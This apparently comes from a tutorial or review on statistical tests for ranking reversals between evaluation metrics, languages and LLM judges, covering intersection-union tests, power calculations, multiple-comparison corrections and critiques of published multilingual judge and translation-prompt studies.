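The significant F1 gap in favor of the terse prompt is no evidence about the direction of the judge gap, so it does not by itself show that the metrics disagree. The judge rated the wordy prompt higher on this test set, but the interval for that gap includes values below zero, so on average the judge may rate the terse prompt slightly higher too. Even if its average ratings for the two prompts were equal, the wordy prompt would come out ahead on about half of all test sets.

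A reversal requires that F1 favor the terse prompt and that the judge favor the wordy one, so the claim fails if either part is false. The intersection-union test, which *Familial inference* (2022) credits to Berger (1982), therefore requires both gaps to be significant. It runs a one-sided test on each gap in the claimed direction and uses the larger p-value for the reversal.

| Metric | Gap | Standard error | Gap / standard error | One-sided p |
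|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | −3.0 | 1.2 | −2.50 | 0.006 |
| Judge | +2.0 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.09 |

The larger value is 0.09, so the reversal is not established at the 5% level. This doesn't show that the metrics agree, because the test set may be too small.

Each test can keep the 5% threshold, even though running two tests often calls for a stricter one. If there is no real reversal, at least one of the two parts is false, and the test of that part passes at most 5% of the time. Both tests therefore pass together at most 5% of the time. *On the Confidence Intervals in Bioequivalence Studies* (2023) gives a formal proof.

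When a result must pass two tests, *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) allows a higher significance level for each, to make up for the difficulty of passing both. The US Food and Drug Administration rejects this in trials of drugs that have to work on two outcomes. A migraine drug, for example, may have to relieve both pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) rules out even an increase from 0.05 to 0.06 or 0.07, because it could make the effect on each outcome harder to interpret.

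For reversals, the FDA's position is safer. If both true gaps are zero and the errors are independent, both tests pass in the required directions only 0.25% of the time (0.05²). But if F1 strongly favors the terse prompt because of answer length, the F1 test passes almost every time, and only the judge's test can prevent a false reversal. Raising the level to 10% would then allow false reversals up to 10% of the time.

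Researchers usually notice a reversal first and choose the directions of the tests afterwards. This would double the error rate for a single gap, but it doesn't for a reversal as long as the errors in the two gaps are not negatively correlated. Once the terse prompt is clearly better on F1, only a significant judge gap in the wordy prompt's favor can complete a reversal, so only errors in that direction can produce a false one. Anyone who wants the level common in drug trials can use 0.025 for each one-sided test.

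### How many questions a reversal needs

Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of questions. To reach the 5% line, the judge gap has to be 1.645 standard errors from zero instead of 1.33. If the gap stays at 2.0, this takes

300 × (1.645 / 1.333)² ≈ 457 questions.

A study planned with 457 questions would still be too small. If the true gap is 2.0, the measured gap will be below 2.0, and so fall short of the significance threshold, about half the time. The judge's test therefore has only 50% power, meaning a 50% chance of detecting a real gap of this size. For 80% power, the true gap must be 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard errors from zero, which takes 1,044 questions.

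| Questions | F1 gap passes | Judge gap passes | Both pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 80% | 38% | 30% |
| 457 | 93% | 50% | 46% |
| 1,044 | over 99% | 80% | 80% |
| 1,446 | over 99% | 90% | 90% |

The last column assumes independent errors. If the errors are positively correlated, a set of questions that happens to suit the wordy prompt raises both gaps. This makes the judge's test more likely to pass and the F1 test less likely to, so the chance that both pass is somewhat lower. In drug trials, a positive correlation raises that chance because both effects have to point the same way.

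Requiring the F1 gap to be significant as well reduces power only slightly in this example, because that gap is easier to detect. The loss of power is greater when the two gaps are equally hard to detect. The FDA calculates that two independent tests with 80% power each have a 64% chance of both passing, and suggests about 90% power for each.

These figures also assume that the true gaps equal the measured ones. A team that runs a larger study because a reversal looked striking can expect smaller gaps the second time, since chance probably inflated the first ones. If the judge's true gap is 1.0 instead of 2.0, reaching 80% power takes about 4,200 questions.

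### How often chance alone reverses the order

Suppose that two systems are equally good under both metrics, so that every measured gap is noise. Let r be the correlation between the two measured gaps over many test sets. We can estimate it from the gaps recorded in the bootstrap, or by correlating the differences on individual questions under F1 with those under the judge. Opposite signs then occur with probability

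arccos(r) / π

*Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) proves this result, known as Sheppard's formula, with a geometric argument. Once both gaps are scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the F1 gap can be written as X and the judge gap as rX + √(1 − r²)·Y, where X and Y are independent standard normal variables. The point (X, Y) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. Each gap is zero along a line through the origin, and the two lines cross at an angle of arccos(r). The gaps have different signs when the point falls in either of the two opposite wedges with that angle. These wedges cover 2 arccos(r) of the full 2π, so the probability that the signs differ is arccos(r)/π.

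| Correlation between the gaps | Chance of opposite signs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 10% |

Ten equally good systems form 45 pairs. If the correlation between the metrics is 0.5, we expect about 15 of these pairs to be reversed even without any real disagreement. But two equal systems produce a reversal that passes the intersection-union test at most 0.5% of the time (2 × 0.05²) if the correlation is zero or positive.

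Chance reversals also become less common as the true difference between the systems grows. If the errors are independent and the same system is truly better by one standard error on both metrics, the measured gaps have opposite signs 27% of the time. At two standard errors, this falls to about 4%. Many reversals among closely matched systems are therefore weak evidence against either metric. Counting reversals over a whole ranking also requires correcting for the number of comparisons.

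### Interactions

It is easier to show that the gap between two prompts depends on the metric (an interaction) than to show that the metric changes which prompt is better (a reversal). In the example, the judge gap exceeds the F1 gap by 5.0 points. If the two estimates correlate at 0.5, the standard error of this difference is √(1.2² + 1.5² − 2 × 0.5 × 1.2 × 1.5) = 1.37. The difference is then 3.6 standard errors from zero, which is strong evidence of an interaction, but the data do not establish a reversal.

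This calculation treats one point of judge score as equal to one point of F1, which is hard to justify. If we convert the same verdicts to a scale from 1 to 5, the judge gap becomes 0.08 and its standard error 0.06. The difference between the gaps is then 3.08, only 2.6 standard errors from zero.

To avoid this, a test for an interaction should first standardize each metric's scores, for example by dividing them by their standard deviation over all the answers. A test for a reversal doesn't need this step, because changing a metric's scale multiplies a gap and its standard error by the same positive number, so the gap's sign and p-value stay the same.

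Standardized units are comparable but not necessarily equally meaningful. A judge that grades erratically has a larger standard deviation, which shrinks its standardized gap, so the resulting interaction could reflect only the judge's noise. If both metrics favor the same system, one by 6 points and the other by 3, doubling the second metric's scores removes the interaction, but no such rescaling can remove a reversal.

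### Agreement categories

Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search engines, have names for the possible outcomes. Otero, Parapar and Ferro (2023), in *How Discriminative Are Your Qrels?*, classify pairs of search systems by whether two ways of scoring them favor the same system and whether the gaps are significant:

| | Same system ahead | Different systems ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Both gaps significant | Active agreement | Active disagreement |
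| Only one gap significant | Mixed agreement | Mixed disagreement |

An established reversal is an active disagreement. The comparison between the terse and wordy prompts is a mixed disagreement. If a pair's gap is not significant under either metric, the table does not cover that pair and its order is unresolved.

Otero and colleagues kept the metric the same and compared results based on a full set of human relevance judgments with results based on a cheaper subset. One test used 66 systems from the 2021 Deep Learning track at TREC, an annual evaluation of search systems. When the subset contained ten documents per query, chosen by the simplest method, Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.46, so roughly 580 of the 2,145 pairs of systems changed order. Of all the pairs, 48 were mixed disagreements and none were active disagreements. More than 500 of the swaps therefore involved systems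 with no significant gap under either set of judgments.

The subset was still a poor substitute for the full set. Of the significant gaps it produced, 55% were not significant in the same direction under the full judgments. The lack of active disagreements may not carry over to two different metrics, because the subset's judgments came from the full set.

*How Much Freedom Does An Effectiveness Metric Really Have?* (Moffat and Mackenzie, 2023) gives an example of mixed agreement. It compares two search systems on 249 queries under six metrics, all of which favored the same system. The gap was significant under precision in the top ten results (p = 0.017) and under NDCG (p = 0.027), which gives more credit for relevant results near the top, but not under three of the others. A table that marked only the significant results could falsely suggest that the metrics disagree.

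Moffat and Mackenzie also show that search metrics can disagree only within limits. If one page of results has relevant documents in first and second place and another has one only in first place, no reasonable metric can score the second page higher. Rules of this kind settled the order of the two systems, or showed a tie, for 213 of the 249 queries. They don't settle the order of the averages, because one system did better on 109 of those queries and the other on 81, and metrics can weight them differently. Moffat and Mackenzie recommend choosing one metric that suits the users and defending that choice, rather than reporting many metrics as a hedge.

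In all such schemes, a tiny change in a p-value can move a pair from one category to another. Thompson and colleagues avoid the threshold by comparing the p-values themselves. For each pair of systems, they calculate 1 − |p₁ − p₂|, where p₁ and p₂ are the two metrics' one-sided p-values for the claim that the same system is better. For the claim that the wordy prompt is better, p is 0.994 under F1 and 0.091 under the judge, so agreement is 0.10. If the p-values were 0.45 and 0.55, the metrics would also favor different systems, but agreement would be 0.90 because neither metric could tell the two systems apart. Thompson and colleagues average this score over all pairs to rank metrics by their agreement with human graders, not to rank the systems.

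### Noise from answers and judges

A model can answer the same question differently each time. Wang separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Rerunning both prompts on the same 300 questions measures only the prediction noise. In Wang's example, two models with no randomness answer 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly. Every rerun would give the same result, but a new set of questions could easily reverse the two-question lead.

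Across many tests of language models, Wang found that prediction noise is typically larger than data noise in paired comparisons. Averaging several answers to each question can therefore make smaller differences detectable. On HumanEval, it lowered the difference needed for significance from about 8 points to between 2 and 4. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, may not help as much. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, lowering it from 0.8 to 0.2 reduced prediction noise but increased data noise, and the total stayed about the same. All these measurements come from tests that mark answers for correctness, so the proportions could differ for token F1 or a judge's grades.

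A judge adds noise of its own if it gives the same answer different grades on different runs. With N questions, K answers per question from each prompt, and m grades per answer, the squared standard error of the judge gap is

D/N + A/(NK) + J/(NKm)

where D, A and J are the variances due to questions, answers and grading. In the example the squared standard error is 1.5² = 2.25. Suppose that questions contribute 0.75 of this, answers 1.00 and grading 0.50. If the gap stays at 2.0, extra work has these effects:

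| Design | Standard error | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 300 questions, one answer, one grade | 1.50 | 0.09 |
| Same answers, each graded five times | 1.36 | 0.07 |
| Five answers per question, each graded once | 1.02 | 0.03 |
| 1,500 questions, one answer, one grade | 0.67 | 0.001 |

Grading the same answers again helps least because it reduces only the last term. New questions help most because they reduce all three terms, but they may need new reference answers. Generating more answers to the old questions takes only computing time.

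When questions have repeated answers or grades, the analysis should first average them within each question and then resample the questions. Treating 1,500 answers to 300 questions as 1,500 independent results would make the standard error too small and could make noise look like a real reversal. Questions about the same document raise a similar problem, so resampling whole documents is safer.

Repetition leaves a judge's bias in place, so even a significant reversal may show only that this judge and F1 order the prompts differently.

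## Testing reversals across many metrics and languages

A study with six systems, eight languages and three metrics has 4,140 possible ranking reversals. The systems form 15 pairs, the 24 combinations of metric and language form 276 pairs, and each pair of systems could reverse between each pair of combinations. Some reversals will appear by chance.

If two systems are equally good in all eight languages and the measurement errors are independent, the gaps between them on a single metric will all have the same sign with probability 2 × (1/2)⁸, which is less than 1%. The sign will therefore almost certainly differ between some languages, and such differences remain common even if one system is truly better in every language.

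| True lead in every language | Chance of a sign change somewhere |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| 1 standard error | 75% |
| 2 standard errors | 17% |
| 3 standard errors | 1% |

The intersection-union rule, which requires both gaps to be significant, removes most of these. But it keeps its 5% error rate only if researchers name the two languages in advance. Suppose system A is far ahead of B in English and exactly tied with it in the other seven languages. Each of the seven has a 5% chance of showing a significant gap in B's favor, so at least one will do so 30% of the time (1 − 0.95⁷), and someone who searches for the most striking pair of languages will report a false reversal.

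One remedy is to look for reversals on half the questions and test them on the other half. Another is to multiply the p-value by the number of languages, which is safe no matter how the errors are correlated.

### Resampling a question in all its languages

Multilingual test sets often contain translations of the same questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the example of MGSM, a set of math problems, and treats all translations of one problem as a cluster. Ordinary standard errors are wrong for such a set because they assume the questions are independent.

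Comparing A and B on 300 questions in eight languages gives 2,400 score differences. Let ρ be the correlation between the differences for the same question in two languages. The squared standard error of the average difference is then 1 + 7ρ times what it would be if all 2,400 differences were independent. If ρ is 0.5, they contain as much information as about 533 independent differences.

The correlation ρ reduces the noise when we compare the gap in English with the gap in Spanish, because a question that suits A in English probably suits A in Spanish too. The variance of the difference between the two gaps, which is the interaction, is 2σ²(1 − ρ)/300, where σ² is the variance of the score differences in one language. An analysis that ignores ρ therefore understates the uncertainty in the average gap and overstates it in the interaction.

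Joint resampling handles both problems. Each bootstrap draw selects questions and includes them in every language, for every system and metric. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) used this method to compare judge instructions written in different languages. It grouped 13,684 judgments in 22 languages by question, so each draw included or excluded all versions of a question together.

Results for several models on the same questions need the same care. *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar* (2026) compared accuracy on English questions with accuracy on back-translated versions, in six combinations of model and test set. Accuracy was higher on the English questions in five combinations and equal in the sixth. If the five were independent, a sign test would give p = 1/32, or about 0.03. The researchers rejected this kind of test because the combinations share questions. Instead, they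 resampled 296 questions, keeping all the model results for each question together, and found an average difference of 2.2 points, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 4.4 that only just excludes zero.

### Correcting for the number of tests

The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. It limits the chance of even one false positive, but with many tests it also misses many real reversals. *Déjà Vu* (Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues, 2025), a paper on what multilingual evaluation can learn from machine translation, notes that the WMT contest uses this correction.

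The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false results among those declared significant. For a rate of 5% with m tests:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the i-th p-value a limit of 0.05 × i / m.
3. Find the largest i whose p-value is within its limit, and accept that result and all those with smaller p-values.

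The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation. Comparisons that share a system may not meet either condition, because a set of questions that happens to favor one system affects every comparison that includes it.

The result also depends on which tests we correct together. *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (2026) ranked six models in Estonian, Finnish, Hungarian and English, and counted how many of the 15 model pairs changed order between two languages. For a quality labeled LRA, between 6 and 9 pairs changed order in five of the six language comparisons, with p-values from 0.01 to 0.03. If we correct only these six tests, all five results remain significant, because the largest of their p-values, 0.03, is below its limit of 0.042. But the study names five qualities, and six tests for each makes 30. If we correct all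 30 together, that limit drops to 0.008 and none of the five results is significant.

### The Gail-Simon test

Medical researchers have a similar problem when a treatment seems to help some patients and harm others. *Detecting Qualitative Interaction* (Bayman, Chaloner and Cowles, 2014) reviews methods for detecting a qualitative interaction, which is a treatment effect that changes sign between groups. The Gail-Simon test, from 1985, looks for a change of sign across all the groups at once, so researchers don't have to pick two to compare.

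Applied to languages, it uses the gap d between systems A and B in each language and its standard error s:

- Q₊ = the sum of (d/s)² over the languages in which A leads
- Q₋ = the sum of (d/s)² over the languages in which B leads
- Q = the smaller of the two

If A is at least as good as B in every language, B's leads are all noise and Q₋ should be small. If B is at least as good everywhere, Q₊ should be small. A large Q is evidence against both possibilities. For k languages, SAS's *The FREQ Procedure*, a manual for statistical software, gives the p-value in a form equivalent to

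p = Σ B(h; k − 1, ½) × P(χ²ₕ > Q), summed over h from 1 to k − 1

where B is the binomial probability of h successes in k − 1 tosses of a fair coin, and χ²ₕ is a chi-square variable with h degrees of freedom. The formula describes the situation without a reversal that most easily produces a false one. A is far ahead in one language and level with B in the rest. B then appears to lead in each of the other k − 1 languages with probability ½, and the squares of h such leads add up to a chi-square variable.

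With two languages, the sum has only one term, and p equals the one-sided p-value of the weaker gap. The test is then the same as the intersection-union rule.

*Test for qualitative interaction by Gail and Simon* (Held, 2024) provides code for the test with data from a clinical trial. The effects in that data are differences in the share of patients who were disease-free after three years.

| Group | Effect | Standard error | (d/s)² |
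|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.163 | 0.0788 | 4.28 |
| 2 | −0.114 | 0.0689 | 2.74 |
| 3 | −0.047 | 0.0614 | 0.59 |
| 4 | −0.151 | 0.0547 | 7.62 |

Q₊ is 4.28 and Q₋ is about 10.9, so Q is 4.28 and p is 0.088. If we had picked groups 1 and 4 after seeing the table and tested only those, p would have been 0.019.

A related method, the range test, uses only the largest standardized lead in each direction. Its p-value on these data is 0.057. According to Piantadosi and Gail, who proposed it, the range test should have more power than the Gail-Simon test when the lead is reversed in only a few groups, and less when it is reversed in several.

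Both tests assume that the gaps are independent. This is reasonable in a trial, where each patient belongs to one group, but not when every language has the same questions. Suppose A is far ahead in one of eight languages and level in the other seven, and the errors in those seven are perfectly correlated. B then appears to lead in all seven or in none, and the false positive rate of the Gail-Simon test rises from 5% to about 12%. Bayman and colleagues mention an extension to correlated estimates, but only for two estimates.

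For more languages, the joint bootstrap can set the threshold. We subtract the observed gaps from the bootstrapped ones, leaving only noise. In each draw, we record the largest remaining gap in B's favor across languages, in standard errors, and find the value that only 5% of draws exceed. We do the same for A and require each gap in the claimed reversal to exceed the value for its side. For eight languages, the threshold would be about 2.49 standard errors if the errors were independent and 1.645 if they were perfectly correlated.

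A non-significant result is weak evidence of agreement, because these tests often miss real reversals. *Estimating the Magnitude of Interaction* (Boos, Brownie and Zhang, 1996) considers a trial with ten groups that is large enough to detect the average effect 80% of the time. In eight groups the effect is 1.5 times the average. In the other two it is as large as the average but has the opposite sign. The Gail-Simon test would detect this reversal at most 35% of the time.

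Sometimes a reversal is likely but too small to matter. Bayman and colleagues reanalyzed a trial of cooling patients during surgery for brain aneurysms. Among men, 69% of cooled patients and 57% of the others had a good outcome, while among women the figures were 64% and 66%. The interaction was significant (p = 0.03), but the Gail-Simon test gave p > 0.2. Using a Bayesian model, they estimated a 0.64 probability that the effects were truly opposite, up from 0.16 before the data. But the probability that the effects were opposite and both large enough to matter to patients (about ten percentage points) was practically zero. A study of prompts could likewise set a smallest gap worth acting on and estimate the probability that both gaps exceed it in opposite directions.

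### Variance decomposition and mixed models

Analysis of variance measures how much of the variation in scores comes from the systems, the languages and their interaction. Here are invented mean scores for two systems:

| | A | B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Spanish | 50 | 60 | 55 |
| Mean | 65 | 60 | 62.5 |

System A is 2.5 points above the overall mean, and English is 7.5 above it. Adding these effects predicts 72.5 for A in English, but the actual score is 80. The remaining 7.5 points are the interaction, which is also +7.5 for B in Spanish and −7.5 in the other two cells. Squaring each effect and adding over the four cells gives 25 for systems, 225 for languages and 225 for the interaction, which total 475. Eta squared is each part's share of that total, or 5%, 47% and 47%.

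In a two-by-two table of systems and languages, the order reverses exactly when the interaction explains more of the variance than the systems do. The language effect doesn't matter, because it raises or lowers both systems together. Larger tables have no such exact rule, but comparing the interaction with the system effect is still more useful than reporting eta squared for the interaction alone. When the analysis uses scores for single answers, differences between questions can account for most of the variance, so even an interaction with an eta squared of 0.02 could reverse many pairs if the systems account for only 0.01. Noise also inflates the interaction, since random errors rarely fit an additive pattern.

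A mixed model separates this noise from the interaction. It describes each score as

score = system + language + system × language + question + error

and treats some of these effects as random draws from a distribution. The questions are usually random, so the model allows for the same question appearing in several languages. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows how this relates to simpler methods. With two models and no clusters, the F statistic from the analysis of variance is the square of the paired t statistic. With clusters, a random effect for each cluster leads to the same correction as clustered standard errors, provided that all questions within a cluster are equally correlated. If the two methods disagree, that assumption may be wrong.

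The system-by-language effect can also be treated as random. The true gaps in different languages then follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation ω. If μ is positive, the order reverses in a share Φ(−μ/ω) of languages, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Boos and colleagues propose the ratio ω/μ as a measure of how serious an interaction is. A ratio of 0.5 implies a reversed order in 2% of languages, a ratio of 1 in 16% and a ratio of 2 in 31%.

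The spread of the measured gaps overstates ω because it includes noise. If the gaps average 4 points with a standard deviation of 5, and each has an independent error of 3 points, then ω is √(25 − 9) = 4 and the order is reversed in about 16% of languages. Using the measured standard deviation of 5 as ω would give 21%.

This approach suits claims about languages in general that treat the tested languages as a sample. A team that serves only Spanish and Arabic speakers needs to know the gaps in those two languages.

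### Intervals for ranks and for agreement

The joint bootstrap also shows how certain a ranking is. In every draw, we rank the systems again and record each one's place. *Beyond statistical significance* (2025) did this 5,000 times for six multilingual models, ranked by their average over tasks. One version of Glot500 came first in 99% of draws, but third place was much less certain, with a version of XLM-R taking it in 54% of draws and another version of Glot500 in 44%.

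The ranks never changed when the researchers kept the languages fixed. But differences between languages were by far the largest source of variation in their data, so a different selection of languages could have changed third place.

The same draws give an interval for Kendall's tau between two metrics or two languages. Noise usually pulls tau down, because random errors scramble closely matched systems differently in each ranking. A useful check is to split the questions into random halves and calculate tau between the two halves under a single metric. If a metric reaches only 0.75 with itself, a tau of 0.70 between two metrics is little evidence that they disagree. (Half the questions give noisier rankings than the full set, so the comparison between metrics should use halves as well.)

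Tau counts a swap between two nearly equal systems as heavily as a swap between two very different ones. Soft Pairwise Accuracy, the average of the p-value agreement that Thompson and colleagues calculate for each pair, avoids this. For N systems, the formula is:

SPA = 2 / (N(N − 1)) × Σ (1 − |pᵢⱼʰ − pᵢⱼᵐ|), summed over all pairs i < j

Here h stands for human scores, m stands for the metric, and each p is the p-value for the claim that system i is better than system j. Suppose the three pairs formed by three systems have human p-values of 0.01, 0.45 and 0.02, and metric p-values of 0.03, 0.55 and 0.04. SPA is then (0.98 + 0.90 + 0.98) / 3 = 0.95. Ordinary pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs that the human scores and the metric put in the same order, is only 0.67 because they order the second pair differently.

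Thompson and colleagues found that SPA distinguishes metrics better than pairwise accuracy does. On the English-to-German data from WMT 2022, with 14 translation systems, pairwise accuracy gave 21 metrics only 11 different values, while SPA gave each metric a different value. SPA's ranking of the metrics also changed less when the researchers removed some of the translation systems.

The p-values could equally come from two languages. But SPA is an average, so a high value can hide an established reversal in one pair of systems. Its baseline is also high, with an expected value of 2/3 if all the systems are equally good and the errors are independent, compared with 1/2 for pairwise accuracy.

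### Seven reversals among six judges

In *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026) apply several of these methods to scores from six models. The models judged the results of 55 software-engineering tasks, with the judge prompt in English, Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish, Turkish or Swahili. The researchers ran each combination of model, task and language under three evaluation frameworks, for a total of 7,920 runs, and averaged the scores over the frameworks.

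The study ranks the judges rather than the systems they score. The judge that awards the highest scores comes first, even if another judge is more accurate. GPT-4o came first in English, Chinese and Turkish, and Gemini 3 Flash came first in the other five languages. These reversals don't show that the language changes which system wins, because a more lenient judge may still put the systems in the same order.

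The reversals are large, however. On a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-4o gave scores 35.63 points higher than GPT-5.4 with the English prompt and 11.25 points lower with the Spanish prompt. Seven of the 15 pairs of judges changed order between at least two languages, and all seven reversals remained significant after correction.

For each of the 15 pairs of judges, Mahmood and colleagues chose the two languages whose gaps had the most negative product. They tested the two gaps with the intersection-union rule, then applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction across pairs. That correction accounts for the number of pairs but not for the search over languages. If one judge is at least as generous as the other in every language, a false reversal requires a significant gap in the wrong direction in at least one of the eight languages. Multiplying the p-values by eight corrects for that search.

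| Judges | Languages chosen | Adjusted p | Multiplied by 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 | English, Spanish | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| GPT-5.4 and Sonnet | Japanese, Swahili | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| GPT-4o and Sonnet | Hindi, Spanish | 0.0019 | 0.015 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini | English, Spanish | 0.0019 | 0.015 |
| GPT-4o and DeepSeek | English, Spanish | 0.0031 | 0.025 |
| GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek | Chinese, Swahili | 0.0119 | 0.095 |
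| Sonnet and DeepSeek | Arabic, Hindi | 0.0246 | 0.197 |

Five of the seven reversals survive testing, and there is no doubt about the strongest. But the five are not independent, because four of them involve GPT-4o's scores in Spanish. Whatever made GPT-4o score so strictly with the Spanish prompt could explain all four.

The estimated interactions show the same pattern. GPT-4o gave scores 20.61 points lower in Spanish than its average generosity and the other judges' Spanish scores would predict, and 11.84 points higher in English. The researchers calculate that, with 55 tasks, all 48 estimates should be within about 10 points of their true values with 95% probability, if the noise is independent, normally distributed and equally large everywhere. GPT-4o's two interactions exceed this margin, but those for Gemini in Arabic (+9.31) and GPT-5.4 in Swahili (+8.39) are within it and may be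 noise.

### Removing the interaction

Mahmood and colleagues propose to correct the scores by subtracting the interaction. They estimate it by double centering:

interaction = score in this language − judge's mean − language's mean + overall mean

We can treat A and B in the earlier table as judges. For A in English, the interaction is 80 − 65 − 70 + 62.5 = 7.5, so the corrected score is 80 − 7.5 = 72.5.

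| | A before | B before | A after | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80 | 60 | 72.5 | 67.5 |
| Spanish | 50 | 60 | 57.5 | 52.5 |

Before the correction, A led by 20 points in English and trailed by 10 in Spanish. Afterwards, A leads by 5 in both, which is its average lead over the two languages. This happens in a table of any size because each corrected mean is the judge's mean plus the language's mean minus the overall mean. The last two terms are the same for every judge within a language, so the gap between two judges is identical in all languages.

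In the study, GPT-4o leads GPT-5.4 by about 16.4 points on average. The correction gives GPT-4o this same lead even in Spanish, where it had trailed by 11.25 points.

On the data used to estimate the interaction, the correction therefore gives every language the same order, so tau between languages must be 1. Mahmood and colleagues call that result a sanity check. For their main result, they estimated the interaction from one sample of tasks and corrected the scores on the remaining tasks, which raised average tau from 0.650 to 0.902. Subtracting pure noise would not have raised tau on new tasks, so the increase shows that the interaction is stable from task to task. But it is not evidence that the corrected order is right, because tau would rise just as much if GPT-4o's greater strictness in Spanish were justified.

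A second result has the same problem. The judge that ranked first after correction was also the best judge on the remaining tasks in 100% of cases, compared with 68.5% for the judge that ranked first on uncorrected scores. But the researchers also removed the interaction from those tasks before identifying the best judge.

Human preferences are a stronger test because they don't depend on the correction. Mahmood and colleagues had five judges score answers from M-RewardBench, a public collection with a preferred and a rejected answer for each item. For 100 items in each of seven languages, they averaged the judges' margins between the two answers and checked whether the average favored the preferred one. Agreement rose from 68.7% before the correction to 76.6% after it, a gain of 7.9 points (95% interval 6.0 to 9.9). They regard this as their best external evidence.

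However, the correction as described can't produce this gain. The judges' interactions in each language add up to zero, so subtracting them leaves the panel's average unchanged. In the small table, the English average is 70 before and after the correction. The gain must come from another step in the calculation, possibly the handling of ties, which counted as disagreement and are common with ratings from 1 to 5. Rounding error in the subtraction can turn an average margin of exactly zero into a tiny positive or negative number. If this broke ties at random, half of them would become agreements, and ties on 16% of items would account for the whole gain. Until someone explains the gain, it is weak support for the correction.

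Even a correct implementation of double centering would not detect or correct a bias that all the judges share, such as being 5 points too harsh in Swahili. It would also erase real differences between languages, so applying it to systems would be a mistake if the goal is to find which one works best in Spanish. Mahmood and colleagues recommend it only when the aim is a single ranking for all languages.

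### What to report

Showing that a ranking reverses requires the gap between every pair of systems, with its standard error, in every language and under every metric. Averages across languages can hide large differences. Kreutzer and colleagues compared Aya Expanse 8B with Qwen2.5 7B in 23 languages, using GPT-4o as the judge. Aya's win rate minus Qwen's averaged 0.49 but ranged from −0.21 in English to 0.93 in Hebrew. In Chinese, even 300 prompts were too few to tell which model was better.

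Readers also need to know how large the search was. Researchers should list all the systems, metrics and languages they examined, state whether they chose the reported pair before seeing the scores, and define the family of tests covered by any correction for multiple comparisons. If the questions are translations, they should also state whether they resampled them jointly. Kreutzer and colleagues also recommend estimating statistical power. In machine translation, about 1,500 source texts are usually enough to rank even close systems, but most of the multilingual test sets they surveyed have fewer than 500 prompts per language.

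Settings that seem minor, such as temperature, can reverse the result. In the same comparison in Portuguese, Aya led by 19.0 percentage points when both models ran at a temperature of 1.0, but Qwen led by 15.2 at 0.75 and by 12.0 at zero. All three gaps were significant. The checklist in *Déjà Vu* therefore includes model versions, exact prompts, metric settings, the variance due to sampling, the outputs and the score for each prompt. With scores for individual prompts, other researchers can rerun the tests and check for reversals that the original study did not consider.

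## Experiments that compare prompting strategies under several metrics

Few experiments vary only the prompt and score the same outputs with more than one metric. Those that do have found clear ranking reversals in translation, simplification and summarization, and close agreement between metrics in some other tasks.

### A translation brief that comes last on BLEU

The sharpest contrast comes from Lai and Li, whose human scores ranked four prompts for translating Spanish editorials in exactly the opposite order from BLEU and BERTScore. The brief gave GPT-5.2 a role, some background, the audience (Chinese readers interested in world affairs) and the purpose (to convey the author's opinion and arguments accurately).

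| Pair | BLEU gap | BERTScore gap | Human gap | Adjusted p (human gap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief − bare | −2.21 | −0.019 | +0.81 | 0.0045 |
| Role − bare | −0.52 | −0.010 | +0.48 | 0.0045 |
| Context − bare | −0.43 | −0.004 | +0.46 | 0.0070 |
| Brief − context | −1.78 | −0.015 | +0.35 | 0.0120 |
| Brief − role | −1.69 | −0.009 | +0.33 | 0.0195 |
| Role − context | −0.09 | −0.006 | +0.03 | 0.84 |

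(The human gaps come from the paper's table of tests and differ by up to 0.03 from the gaps between its average scores.)

Lai and Li tested only the gaps in human scores for significance. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks paired differences by size and checks whether the large ones mostly favor the same side, and they corrected for nine comparisons. Without tests of the BLEU and BERTScore gaps, none of the six reversals is established. Still, the automatic scores put the prompts in the same order in all four editorials, and the brief got a higher human score than the bare prompt in all 12 comparisons.

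Those 12 comparisons reuse the same four editorials. In a sign test that counts each editorial as one observation, a gap with the same sign in all four has a one-sided p-value of 1/16, or about 0.06. A fifth editorial with the same result would lower it to about 0.03. The study therefore shows that the metrics give conflicting results for these four texts, but it is too small to show that they would do so for newspaper editorials in general.

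The translators' error marks show what the brief improved:

| Errors in 12 translations | Bare | Role | Context | Brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awkward style | 38 | 29 | 22 | 19 |
| Unidiomatic style | 38 | 40 | 41 | 40 |
| Punctuation and grammar | 19 | 17 | 18 | 16 |
| Mistranslation | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Almost all the improvement comes from less awkward style. Major style errors fell from 2.0 per translation under the bare prompt to 0.5 under the brief. On accuracy alone, the bare prompt would come first, as it does on BLEU, although three mistranslations per prompt are too few for a firm conclusion. The human ranking doesn't depend much on the penalty for mistranslations. The brief would lose its lead of about 0.8 points only if the penalty for each mistranslation rose by more than 3 points, and the largest penalty for any error is 0.5.

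The automatic scores depended on a single reference. The two translators had a professional translation as a guide to register, so their judgments were not entirely independent of one translator's choices either. They marked the outputs separately and then settled their disagreements. The study kept only the agreed marks, so nobody can calculate how often they agreed at first.

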